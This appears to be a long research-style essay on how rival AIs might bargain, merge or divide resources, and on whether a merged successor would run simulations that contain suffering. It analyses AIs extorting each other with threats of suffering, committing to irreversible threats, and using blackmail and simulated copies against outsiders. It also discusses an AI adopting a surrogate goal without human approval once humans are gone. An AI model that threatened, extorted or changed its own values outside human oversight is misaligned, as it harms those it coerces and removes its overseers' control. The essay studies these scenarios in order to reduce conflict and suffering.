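The ordinary Nash bargaining solution takes the disagreement point as given. In 1953 John Nash published a version in which the parties choose it. Each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then apply the ordinary solution from that point.

Both parties know how the bargaining will work, so they choose their threats for their effect on the final deal. A useful threat hurts the other party a lot and the threatener only a little. Nash had to assume that something would force the parties to keep their word, since a party whose threat had failed would usually prefer not to carry it out.

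*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a related family of rules, in which each side chooses the threat that maximises its own utility minus the other side's. A's utility is −S, where S is the amount of suffering, and B's is output, so B would choose the threat that maximises output + S. B would plan for a breakdown in talks as if it valued suffering, although it doesn't care about suffering.

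### How a threat can keep the factories painful

If A has a 10% chance of winning a fight and painless production reduces output by 2%, fighting is worth −0.9 to A and 0.9 to B. The Nash bargaining solution then makes all production painless.

Now suppose B commits to producing S = 20 if it wins a fight, at a cost of 10% of its output. (These figures are illustrative, like the others.) Fighting is now worth 0.9 × −20 = −18 to A and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to B. If f is the share of production that becomes painless, A's gain from a deal is 17 + f and B's is 0.19 − 0.02f. The Nash solution maximises

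(17 + f)(0.19 − 0.02f)

The product is 3.23 when f = 0 and falls steadily to 3.06 when f = 1, so every factory stays painful.

The threat works because it makes any deal look like a very large gain for A. Making all production painless would raise A's gain only from 17 to 18, about 6%, while cutting B's from 0.19 to 0.17, about 11%.

B never carries out its threat, but the merged successor still causes one unit of suffering. This is slightly worse for A than an ordinary fight, which would have caused 0.9 units on average. A still accepts the compromise because refusing it under the threat would lead to 18 units.

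Smaller threats may achieve less, or nothing. The table assumes that carrying out any of the threats would take 10% of B's output.

| Suffering B threatens to cause if it wins | A's payoff from fighting | Painless share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | −0.9 | 100% |
| 5 | −4.5 | 100% |
| 10 | −9 | 75% |
| 11 | −9.9 | 30% |
| 20 | −18 | 0% |

The threat to cause 20 units would also achieve nothing if carrying it out took more than about 31% of B's output, because B would then have too much to lose from a fight.

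A can make threats too. It doesn't care about paperclips, so it loses nothing by destroying them. Suppose A could destroy a quarter of B's remaining output even if B won. B's payoff from fighting would fall from 0.81 to about 0.61, and the Nash solution would make all production painless again. But if the talks then failed, there would probably be 20 units of suffering and far fewer paperclips.

### Refusing to bargain from a threat

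A could insist on bargaining as if B had never made the threat. To do this, A needs a way to tell threats from the ordinary consequences of a fight. One test is whether B would do the same thing if it couldn't influence A. In that case, B would still run factories that cause suffering after a victory, but it would have no reason to devote a tenth of its output to creating extra suffering.

If B expects A to refuse, B does worse by threatening, because it gets 0.98 from the deal without threats and 0.81 from a fight in which it has to carry out the threat. But B might already have committed itself to the threat, or might not believe that A will refuse. A's refusal would then lead to an expected 18 units of suffering instead of one, so the parties that care most about suffering may find it hardest to keep refusing threats.

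Yudkowsky has suggested a softer policy of giving in often enough to avoid most disasters but not often enough to make the threat worthwhile. B gets 1 if A gives in and 0.81 if A refuses. If A refuses slightly more than 10.5% of the time, B expects less than the 0.98 it would get without threatening. If B threatens anyway, expected suffering is about 2.8 units, compared with 18 if A always refused.

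A has to refuse B's threats more often to deter them when painless production is less efficient. If painless production yielded 10% less output, the Nash solution without threats would make 55% of production painless and give B a payoff of 0.945. A would then have to refuse about 29% of the time to make the threat unprofitable, and expected suffering would be about 5.9 if B threatened anyway.

### The ROSE value

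The parties could instead adopt a bargaining rule that rewards threats less. In 2022, a writer using the name Diffractor proposed one such rule, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* page, which collects writing on mergers of this kind, lists the proposal.

The rule works as if one party, chosen at random, moved first and claimed as much as it could while leaving the other just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The result is the average over the possible orders. Neither party gets a larger share for being able to hurt the other at no benefit to itself.

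When the trade-off is linear, as it is between A and B, the rule picks the midpoint between the best deal for A that B would still prefer to a fight and the best deal for B that A would still prefer to a fight. Without threats, these deals are 100% and 10% painless production, so the rule gives 55%. After B threatens 20 units of suffering, A would accept a deal with no painless production, so the midpoint is now between 100% and 0%, and the rule gives 50%. A threat of 1,000 units would also give 50%.

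Under the ROSE value, A therefore loses only 5 percentage points to B's threat, compared with all 100 under the Nash solution. But if nobody makes threats, A gets less from the ROSE value than from the Nash solution. Once B has a credible threat, it gets 1 under the Nash solution and 0.99 under the ROSE value, so it has no reason to agree to use the ROSE value.

Diffractor calls the rule only "threat-resistant" because some threats still work. For example, B could rig its factories before the talks so that any switch to the painless process set off the extra suffering. Any reward from such a threat depends on what the threatener stands to gain, not on how badly it could hurt its victim. If both parties became very good at these threats, the result would approach a coin toss over which of them got its way completely.

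It is also hard to write a rule that blocks these threats without blocking useful offers. "I will hurt you unless you do this" and "I will reward you if you do this" both make one party's action depend on the other's. In some bargaining problems, the ROSE value also allows several outcomes, so the parties would have to bargain again to choose one.

### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to expect threats from B and try to make them harmless. Tobias Baumann, who researches risks of extreme suffering, proposed it in 2017. A party gives its representative an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten that goal instead of anything the party cares about.

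*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

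In the paperclip example, A could send a representative that objected to a large pile of blank tiles as strongly as to 20 units of suffering. B could then threaten to spend a tenth of its output on tiles. If the talks failed and B won, it would make the tiles and spend the rest on painful factories, so the expected suffering from a fight would be 0.81 units instead of 18.

But A's representative has to give in to the new threat as readily as it would have to the old one, or B would have no reason to switch. So if the talks succeed, every factory stays painful. If the talks have a 10% chance of failing, expected suffering would be about 0.98 with the surrogate goal and 2.7 without it. Nearly all of the remaining suffering is a by-product of ordinary production, which a surrogate goal does not reduce.

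If A and B cared equally about which threat B used, B might still choose the original threat. A could break the tie by making its representative slightly less willing to give in to threats of suffering. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this is risky because, if the threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the representative has changed its response to a real threat.

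The researchers also tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn its own money. A successful method would make the model equally likely to give in to either threat.

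Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning the model on examples or splitting the task into three separate steps. The steps were to detect a threat against the surrogate goal, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The model that made the final decision received only the ordinary threat, so it could not refuse on the grounds that burning money was harmless. Splitting the task also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

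A model with a surrogate goal could start trying to stop people burning money even when nobody was threatening anyone, so the researchers tested for this side effect in 1,216 further scenarios. A merger would raise the same problem on a larger scale. If A's representative wrote the surrogate goal into the compromise, the successor might spend resources preventing piles of tiles for as long as it existed. A would therefore want to use the surrogate goal in the talks but put its original goal into the successor.

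The experiments show that a target can learn roughly the right responses, but they don't test whether a rival would believe the target would respond that way. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results may not carry over to much more capable systems. Before the researchers adjusted their prompts, some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones.

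### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a class of methods that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain and leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what would be fair, and neither has to demand less.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on these methods gives an example in which two rival AIs negotiate over the values of a shared successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Under a safe Pareto improvement called renegotiation, both AIs keep their demands but agree that if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using such a device. Alternatively, they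 could simulate the war and accept the result.

If A and B agreed in this way to fight without the extra suffering, a failed negotiation would lead to 0.9 units on average instead of 18. But B might then demand more, because failure would no longer be so bad. A would take part only if it could be sure that doing so wouldn't encourage this.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two versions of that condition. The weaker one requires B to make the same demand whether or not A takes part. The stronger one also requires this to be the demand B would have made if it had known beforehand that A wouldn't take part. Suppose B expects A to join and so demands 60% whether or not A does, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that A would stay out. B then meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Researchers disagree about whether the stronger one is necessary.

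*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part in a form of renegotiation that leaves no party worse off than if it had fully given in to the other side's demands. In the paperclip example, giving in means one unit of suffering, so A would face no more than that even if negotiation failed.

The result assumes that the parties make their commitments independently and can check how each other's program would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that A doesn't expect B to bargain harder if B refuses to join. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting the first assumption may not be necessary, but it has not yet checked this precisely.

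Other recent work explores different ways to build such agreements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies how to infer that one game is a safe improvement on another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. In a 2026 paper summarised by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have representatives play a "token game". A rule the parties chose beforehand then turns the game's result into an outcome of the real dispute.

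The parties might still insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would leave them with another bargaining problem. They might also act too late. B could adopt a surrogate goal after setting its demands, and its opponents would then face those demands from a party that no longer had much to fear from conflict.

Safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid it to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war had killed the humans, no one could give that approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

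### What happens if someone carries out a threat

Forethought worries that even a few threats, if carried out, could cancel much of the value of trade between people with different moral views. This is most likely if bad outcomes matter more than good ones of the same size or if bad outcomes take fewer resources to create.

In the paperclip example, even a small chance of failed talks could cancel everything A gained from the possibility of a merger. Suppose A holds out for a painless deal, but there is a 5% chance that the talks fail after B has committed to its threat. Expected suffering is then 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, the same as A would have expected from a fight without threats.

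Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out. Forethought thinks people with the best moral views could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to threaten others. Will MacAskill concludes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that the future could end up worse than nothing if nobody prevents threats.

These are arguments about what could happen. Forethought doesn't estimate how often anyone would carry out a threat, and says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. There is little public research, partly because people worry that writing about threats could encourage them.

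### Can verified commitments make threats less credible?

Once B has beaten A, B would lose a tenth of its output and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If A could inspect B and see that it would not follow through, A could ignore the threat. B therefore has to commit itself in a way that A can check, which it could do with the same technology that would let rivals trust each other's promises.

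A could use the same technology to prove that it would refuse. If B saw this proof before committing, it would have nothing to gain from the threat. But B might commit first, and then A would have a strong reason to give in. Each party would therefore want to commit first, possibly before either had thought carefully.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how such a race could go wrong. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource, and by the time either can verify what the other has done, neither can back down. They could avoid this by promising to withdraw any demand that turned out to conflict with the other's. But an AI that made this promise would invite its rival to demand more, so both might prefer commitments they couldn't withdraw.

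A and B would do better to inspect each other before either made a threat. Each could agree to use the result of an ordinary fight as the starting point for bargaining, if the other had not committed to doing anything worse. They would have to check for hidden commitments, including any built into other systems they controlled, and keep checking until the merger was complete.

B would give up very little by agreeing to a ban on threats. Under the Nash solution, a successful threat increases B's output from 0.98 to 1, while a failed one reduces its expected output to 0.81. B should therefore accept the ban unless it is at least 89% sure that A would give in. If B were much stronger, it might well be that sure. Forethought doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

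## Whether simulations containing suffering would continue after a merger

Suppose A, which wants only to minimise suffering, and B, the paperclip maximiser, have banned threats and made every factory painless. Their successor could still cause suffering inside its own computers. It would run programs to predict people, study planets and train workers, and some of these programs might be detailed enough to contain minds. An instrumental simulation is a program of this kind, run for its results regardless of what the minds in it experience.

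### How a useful computation could contain a mind

A system could predict how an official will react to an ultimatum by looking up how similar officials have behaved, or by simulating this official's memories, fears and reasoning in detail. The more accurate the simulation, the closer it comes to being a person who has just received an ultimatum. Even a rough model of a person may be conscious.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls harm to minds inside an AI's own computations "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for a reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, summarises his example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) points out that simulated minds could one day make up most minds, so an AI that mistreated them could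 cause suffering on an enormous scale.

Minds could also appear in programs that weren't written to model anyone. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik imagines an AI that studies string theory by dividing the work among many research teams that are parts of its own software. The teams compete for computing power by producing good findings, much as scientists compete for grants, and they might be enough like agents to deserve moral concern. Teams that suffered would be suffering subroutines, which Tomasik distinguishes from "sentient simulations", explicit models of organisms that are accurate enough to be conscious.

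### Would these computations be conscious?

Philosophers disagree about whether any computer program could be conscious. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) accepts substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on having the right computational structure and not on what that structure is made of. If this is right, an accurate enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and some AIs built quite differently from brains could be too. The paper rejects the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm does not get anyone wet.

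If Searle is right, the successor can run any simulation without hurting anyone, and A would waste bargaining power by asking for limits. If he is wrong but the contract follows his view, the successor could run simulations containing a great deal of suffering that its goal doesn't count. A would probably consider that much worse than wasting bargaining power.

People who accept digital consciousness disagree about how simple a conscious program can be. Bostrom and Shulman think that a significant degree of consciousness takes a lot of computation and complexity. Tomasik thinks that all systems are at least marginally conscious, but that the degree matters enormously.

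Tomasik bases part of his case on global workspace theory, which holds that many unconscious processes in the brain compete for attention, and that the winner's message becomes conscious when it is broadcast to the rest of the brain. In one computer model of the theory, this happens about ten times a second. Tomasik points out that newsrooms and stock exchanges also pick out important information and broadcast it to many receivers, which then change what they do. He doesn't claim to know whether a stock exchange is conscious.

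Bostrom and Shulman also expect something like global workspace theory or one of two related theories to be true, so agreeing on a theory doesn't settle the question. The theory might be correct about human brains without implying that everything with a similar structure is conscious.

No accepted test could resolve these disagreements. Bostrom and Shulman say it is unclear whether even present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. A superintelligent successor might find the answer, but the parties must agree on its goal before they build it.

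### When the successor would run a painful simulation

The successor compares a painful simulation with the best alternative, which may be a painless substitute or no simulation at all. It runs the painful simulation only if the extra usefulness, multiplied by the weight on output, is greater than the extra suffering, multiplied by the weight on suffering.

Suppose output has a weight of 0.9 and suffering has a weight of 0.1. A simulation adds 0.001 to output, perhaps by improving the design of a factory, and causes 0.005 units of suffering. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates.) Its score is

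0.9 × 0.001 − 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0004

so the successor will run it if there is no alternative. A non-sentient version that adds only 0.0009 to output scores 0.9 × 0.0009 = 0.00081, so the successor will use that version instead. It would prefer the non-sentient version even if this were only half as useful as the painful one. It would go back to the painful one if the substitute were less than about 44% as useful.

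A's modest weight is therefore enough to eliminate painful simulations that have a reasonable substitute, but not all of those without one. A hundred different simulations like the one above, all without substitutes, would cause 0.5 units of suffering, half as much as running every factory painfully.

A's weight can also reduce how often the successor repeats a simulation. Suppose each run is half as useful as the one before, because more of what it shows is already known, and each run uses computing power worth 0.00001 of output. B alone would run the simulation seven times. The successor would run it once, because a second run would add only 0.0005 to output, which isn't enough to justify another 0.005 units of suffering.

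### Simulations of the rival

A and B have strong reasons to model each other before they sign. If A exaggerated its chance of winning, as in the earlier example, B could lose about another 0.005 of output, so a simulation that exposed the exaggeration would be worth five times as much to B as the factory simulation. B would also want to know whether A was likely to keep its side of the deal.

At this stage there is no compromise utility function, so nothing makes B give any weight to suffering. B would run the simulation no matter how much suffering it contained. A would be more reluctant, but might accept some suffering in a simulation that helped it avoid a worse deal.

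These simulations might contain people as well as the rival AI. To predict a war, B might model the generals, officials and engineers whose decisions would affect the result, and perhaps the civilians under attack. If the rivals settled their dispute with a simulated war instead of a real one, simulated people might live through it.

A could reduce B's need for such simulations by opening its code and records to inspection early. The parties could also agree to limit simulations before the main talks, although neither could easily check what the other was running.

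Most of these simulations would end after the merger because the parties would no longer need to model or pressure each other. *Superintelligence 12* mentions blackmail and another tactic from Bostrom's book, creating "indexical uncertainty" in outside creatures. For example, an AI could make many simulated copies of someone so that the real person couldn't tell whether they were a copy. The successor might still use either tactic against outsiders, such as a power that had refused to join.

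### Simulations of other civilisations

The successor would still need to understand civilisations elsewhere in the universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an advanced civilisation might simulate the evolution of different kinds of life to predict what others are like and avoid harmful encounters with them. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might use such simulations to estimate the location of the Great Filter, the step or steps that make it so rare for life to develop into a detectable civilisation.

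Simulated evolution could involve an extreme amount of suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, most wild animals die in pain soon after birth, and a superintelligence might repeat evolution on vast numbers of simulated planets.

Merging would remove some duplicate simulations. Two indifferent rivals that hid their findings from each other might each run the same ones, while their successor would need to run them only once. But the successor would also have more computing power and might expect to reach more of the universe, so it could have both the ability and a reason to simulate more civilisations. If it wanted to cooperate with distant agents by the evidential reasoning described earlier, it would need to estimate what those agents valued, which might take more simulations.

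The amount of pain in these simulations would depend on what the successor used them to study. It could leave out animals entirely if it were estimating how often simple life appears, but it might need detailed models of social animals, including how they respond to injury and loss, to find out what intelligent species tend to want. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that whoever ran the simulations might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save time and effort. If the successor's utility function gave weight to suffering, it would have a reason to make the effort to remove it, but it might still keep the suffering where accuracy was valuable enough.

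### Science and forecasting

The successor would also continue doing research. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* lists consciousness, cognitive enhancement and changes in values among the subjects that simulations could help study. It warns against assuming that superintelligent systems will make large research simulations unnecessary before anyone can run them.

Better mathematics might replace some of these simulations. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule, and a superintelligence might predict a society without modelling every mind in it. A sceptic in the Center on Long-Term Risk's dialogue suggests that intelligence might eventually come down to solving large mathematical problems, with little need for agent-like programs. Tomasik accepts that large-scale approximations sometimes work, but finds it hard to see how they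 could solve very specific problems that depend on detailed data.

Sentience Institute points out that simulations need conscious minds for some purposes but not others. A forecast of traffic or prices may need only people's outward behaviour, so a non-sentient model could be enough. Such a model might not work for studying how grief feels.

A merged AI could have more use for simulated people if one of the merging parties cared about humans. B would have little interest in human psychology once no human could threaten its factories. A successor that had to give humans good lives would need to predict what would please or harm them, and might test its plans on simulated people first. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* describes an AI that mistreats simulated beings to learn how to treat real people well.

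Simulated tests could still be better than real ones. The Sentience Institute suggests simulation could reduce participants' suffering or make it possible to ask for their consent. If the successor would otherwise experiment on real animals or people, even an imperfect simulation might reduce the harm.

### Workers that learn through pain

Sotala and Gloor argue that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI indifferent to suffering might therefore use pain to control its workers, whether robots or programs, if that were the most efficient method.

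The workers' lives might contain little pleasure to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggests that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escaping from danger, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and social ties. An AI that wanted fixed responses from its workers and supplied everything they needed might find their fear useful but not their joy.

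Tomasik expects such workers to enjoy working as hard as possible. Humans evolved to dislike exertion because it uses energy, but a designer could build a robot that wanted to do exactly its assigned task. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss". Such a worker might feel wonderful when it succeeded and merely good when it failed. Tomasik contrasts this with "gradients of agony", in which the only reward for success is temporary relief from discomfort. If both designs worked about equally well, even a small weight on suffering would make the successor choose gradients of bliss.

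Nobody knows whether workers that don't suffer would work equally well. Bostrom has pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive in some conditions. Bad experiences affect humans more than good ones do, so pain might be a stronger training signal, although this may not apply to minds designed differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that if workers that don't suffer are very easy to design, large-scale suffering from this source is unlikely by default. If they are hard to design, some agents may not have enough reason to make the effort.

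A merger could give the successor more time to find a painless design, because the main rivals would no longer have to race each other. Tomasik argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* that AIs built in a hurry are less likely to include safeguards against sentient simulations and suffering subroutines.

But other parties to the merger might object to the delay. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI that wanted to maximise happiness and took this figure literally might send out robots with suffering subroutines instead of waiting for a better design. If such an AI had a large weight in the compromise, the successor might do the same.

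The successor's parts might also still compete with each other after a merger. The sceptic in Tomasik's dialogue argues that the parts of one AI all serve the same goal, so they don't need to compete as animals do. Tomasik replies that the parts of a human brain may compete even though they belong to one person, and that a process might be able to suffer without competing.

### Research that the suffering-averse party might want

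A might want some painful simulations itself, because it would need to know which processes hurt in order to design painless workers. Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and algorithmic basis of suffering, partly to find out how likely suffering subroutines are. Theory might answer some of these questions, but testing a theory could mean running a process that might suffer.

Suppose an experiment causes 0.005 units of suffering and leads to a design that prevents 0.05 units later. A successor that A built alone would run the experiment, because doing so would reduce total suffering by 0.045 units. If A refused on principle to create beings in order to hurt them, it would have to add a prohibition to its goal, because a goal that counts only total suffering permits the experiment.

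A could ask the successor to experiment only on minds that had given informed consent. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard, particularly when someone has engineered a mind to give it. They would try to avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its creation.

The results might also be dangerous. Research showing which processes cause the most suffering would help A avoid them, but it would also help a sadistic party or someone making threats. The Sentience Institute thinks that people who design and use research simulations tend to underestimate how others could misuse them.

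### What the contract counts as suffering

The successor minimises whatever the contract defines as suffering, so whether a simulation passes the decision rule can depend on which minds the definition includes. For example, a full simulation of evolution might add 0.001 to output, and a simplified version 0.0005. The weights are still 0.9 for output and 0.1 for suffering. The table shows how three definitions might change the successor's choice.

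| What counts as able to suffer | Suffering counted in the full simulation | Score of the full simulation | Suffering counted in the simplified version | Score of the simplified version | What the successor runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like minds only | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.00045 | Full simulation |
| All animal-like minds | 0.02 | −0.0011 | 0 | 0.00045 | Simplified version |
| Any process that avoids something | 0.1 | −0.0091 | 0.01 | −0.00055 | Neither |

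B gets 0.001 of output under the narrowest definition, 0.0005 under the middle one and nothing under the broadest. It therefore has a reason to argue for the narrowest one, even if it has no opinion about which beings can suffer.

The definition of which minds count can affect A as much as A's weight does. For the successor to choose the simplified version over the full one, A needs more than 50% of B's weight if only human-like minds count, but only 2.5% if all animal-like minds count. If B offered to double A's weight in return for the narrowest definition, A would probably lose by accepting.

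B would have allies. People who want to preserve nature might ask the parties to exclude wild animals, and companies might ask the same for their worker programs. Sotala and Gloor imagine huge online games in which players kill thousands of sentient characters for fun, and such players could have a reason to want these characters excluded too. Even a party that sincerely wanted to prevent suffering might leave out non-human minds because it had only thought about humans.

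### Writing a definition that works

One possible definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who lists four conditions he considers necessary for suffering. A being must be conscious, it must experience the suffering as its own, the experience must feel bad, and the being must be unable to doubt that it feels bad.

Tomasik thinks this leaves out too much. A depressed person might feel that the whole world is bad without thinking of the badness as their own. Someone who steps on a sharp object might be unsure whether they feel pain or only imagine it, but the pain could still matter. If the contract used Metzinger's conditions and Tomasik were right, the successor could remove its workers' sense of self and leave them in pain that no longer counted under the contract.

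Asking minds whether they are suffering would not be enough either, because a contented mind might contain a suffering one. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a happy digital actor to play a character in pain. But if the actor did so by creating a detailed model of the character inside its own mind, the character might suffer while the actor felt fine, and a definition that considered only the actor would miss that suffering.

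The same problem could arise among much simpler processes. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* considers a program in which several components vote on what to do next. A component that loses the vote might have wanted to win, or only to report how good its option looked. An observer couldn't tell which from the vote alone and would need to know more, such as whether the component had tried to improve its chances of winning.

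It is also unclear how to count such processes. Suppose 20 programs write to the same part of a disk, each replacing what the previous one wrote. If we interpret each program as wanting its own data to stay there, 19 of them have failed. If we interpret each as wanting only some data to be on the disk, they have all succeeded. The same processes could therefore count as a large amount of suffering or none, depending on which interpretation the contract uses.

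Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. B might argue that an exact repetition adds nothing new. Under a contract based on B's view, the successor could run the same painful simulation a million times and count its suffering only once.

A broad definition of suffering could also make a merger harder to agree on. The page from Reducing Suffering suggests that eliminating suffering in simple processes may be impossible without giving up computation altogether. If A cared about those processes, even its supposedly painless factories would contain suffering, because computers would run them. A world full of paperclips would no longer satisfy A completely, and B would have to give up much more output to reduce the suffering that remained.

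A might even prefer B's goal to a more humane one. Human brains are complex systems with fairly intelligent parts, so simulating happy humans might create more suffering subroutines than running paperclip factories. B's future still might not be better for A, because B might run many evolution simulations. The page leaves open how much simple processes matter.

### Doubtful minds and who judges them

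When it is unclear whether simulated minds can suffer, the parties could weight the suffering by the probability that they can. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the animal-like minds in the evolution simulation can suffer. If they can, the full simulation causes 0.02 units of suffering, so the expected amount is 0.008. The full simulation then scores 0.0001 and the simplified version scores 0.00045, so the successor uses the simplified one.

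B might prefer a rule that counts a mind only if it is more likely than not to suffer. With a 40% chance of suffering, the simulation would count as painless and the successor would run the full version. This rule ignores a large risk to A.

A stricter rule would treat every process as able to suffer unless a test showed otherwise. Yudkowsky has proposed a similar test for whether a program is a person, which returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It can safely return "don't know" for many harmless programs, as long as it never returns "definitely not a person" for a person. The difficulty is getting the test to rule out personhood for enough useful programs, because if it did so for none, the successor could do almost nothing. A program that was not a person might still be able to suffer, as many animals can, so A would need a broader version of the test.

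Using probabilities has a similar problem when the possible amount of suffering is large. If there were a 1% chance that simple processes in the simulation caused 100 units of suffering, the expected amount would be one unit, and the successor would stop the simulation. B could protect itself by refusing to agree to a broad definition unless the contract limited how much output the successor could give up to prevent suffering.

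A and B would also have to agree on whose probabilities to use. Under Critch's method, A's views about consciousness would determine A's part of the score. This gives A a reason to exaggerate its confidence that simple programs can suffer. B would probably want to agree on a common estimate before the merger.

The parties might prefer to let the successor work out the definition after it had learned more. A would benefit if they had overlooked some kind of suffering, but B would be agreeing to a limit on its output that it couldn't predict. The research might also be harmful. To predict what people would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, the successor might simulate those people in enough detail to make them conscious.

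A would also need a way to detect suffering that the successor had hidden or misclassified. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to private hardware, report any crimes and then discard its other memories of the inspection. The inspector's source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. They also note that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Their inspector is meant for a society with many separate powers, and after a complete merger it would have no independent authority to report to unless the parties had kept one.

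Putting a precise definition of suffering into the successor's goal creates another risk, because an error could reverse the goal and make the successor try to create as much suffering as possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes a similar error, in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to minimise text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model maximise it. Sotala and Gloor discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to reduce this kind of risk by never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not direct it towards the worst outcomes. A could not easily follow this advice, because the successor needs a definition of suffering to prevent it. If B had won outright, its goal would have contained no term for suffering that an error could reverse.

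## Merger compared with a single winner, divided territory and war

Rival systems that reject a merger still have to settle who controls what. They could fight until one of them wins, or divide the available resources, with or without trading afterwards. The earlier three-party example, with its illustrative figures, helps compare these options. A wants only to minimise suffering and has a 10% chance of winning a fight, B wants paperclips and has an 85% chance, and C wants suffering and has a 5% chance. Suffering would be 0 if A controlled everything, 1 if B did and 20 if C did.

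### Four arrangements for the same three parties

If the parties divide all resources in proportion to their chances of winning, A keeps its 10% free of suffering, B causes 0.85 units by running painful factories on its 85%, and C causes 1.0 unit with its 5%. The total is 1.85 units, the same as the expected suffering from a fight that destroys nothing.

The two totals match because suffering in this example rises in proportion to the resources each party controls. Tomasik makes the same point about the parties' own payoffs. If a party doesn't mind risk, we can treat a 10% chance of controlling the whole future as certain control of a tenth of it.

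| Arrangement | Expected suffering | Possible amounts | B's expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight with a single winner | 1.85 | 0, 1 or 20 | 0.85 |
| Division without trade | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Division, with A paying B to go painless | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 to 0.931 |
| Merger of all three | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.955 |
| Merger of A and B, which then fights C | 1.0 | 0 or 20 | 0.931 |
| Merger of A and B, which then divides resources with C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.931 |

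A three-way merger can't do better than 1.85 because C would refuse anything less.

The third column matters to anyone who thinks the badness of suffering grows faster than its amount. If badness were the square of the amount, the fight would score 0.85 × 1 + 0.05 × 400 = 20.85, and the division only about 3.4. Anyone with this view would much rather give C a small territory for certain than risk C winning everything. Someone who cared mainly about the chance of a future with no suffering would prefer the fight, because division guarantees that C will have some victims.

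### Trading after a division

Division works well for parties that need only a limited territory. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into a utopia that fits common-sense values, while a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. Both get nearly everything they want. Division cannot satisfy A, because A objects to suffering in B's and C's territory as much as in its own. Its tenth of the resources is useful mainly for trade.

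B's territory yields 0.85 paperclips with the painful process and 0.833 with the painless one. To make 0.85 paperclips painlessly, B needs 0.85 ÷ 0.98, or about 86.7%, of all resources. A can therefore get B to use only the painless process by ceding about 1.7% of all resources to B, which leaves A with 8.3%. Suffering falls from 1.85 to 1.0, and all of the remaining suffering is in C's territory.

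A might use this remainder to persuade C to give up its victims. Suppose C also wants monuments to itself, and values resources spent on them half as much as resources spent on suffering. C would agree if A doubled C's territory, which would take another 5% of all resources. No suffering would remain, whereas the best three-way merger left 0.43 units in the same case. The merger does worse because C has to agree to all of its terms and also expects compensation for losing the suffering in B's factories. After a division, A and B can make a deal without C's consent.

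C would probably foresee this deal, but fighting would not help C. A and B would unite against it, and C would again expect only 1.0 units of suffering.

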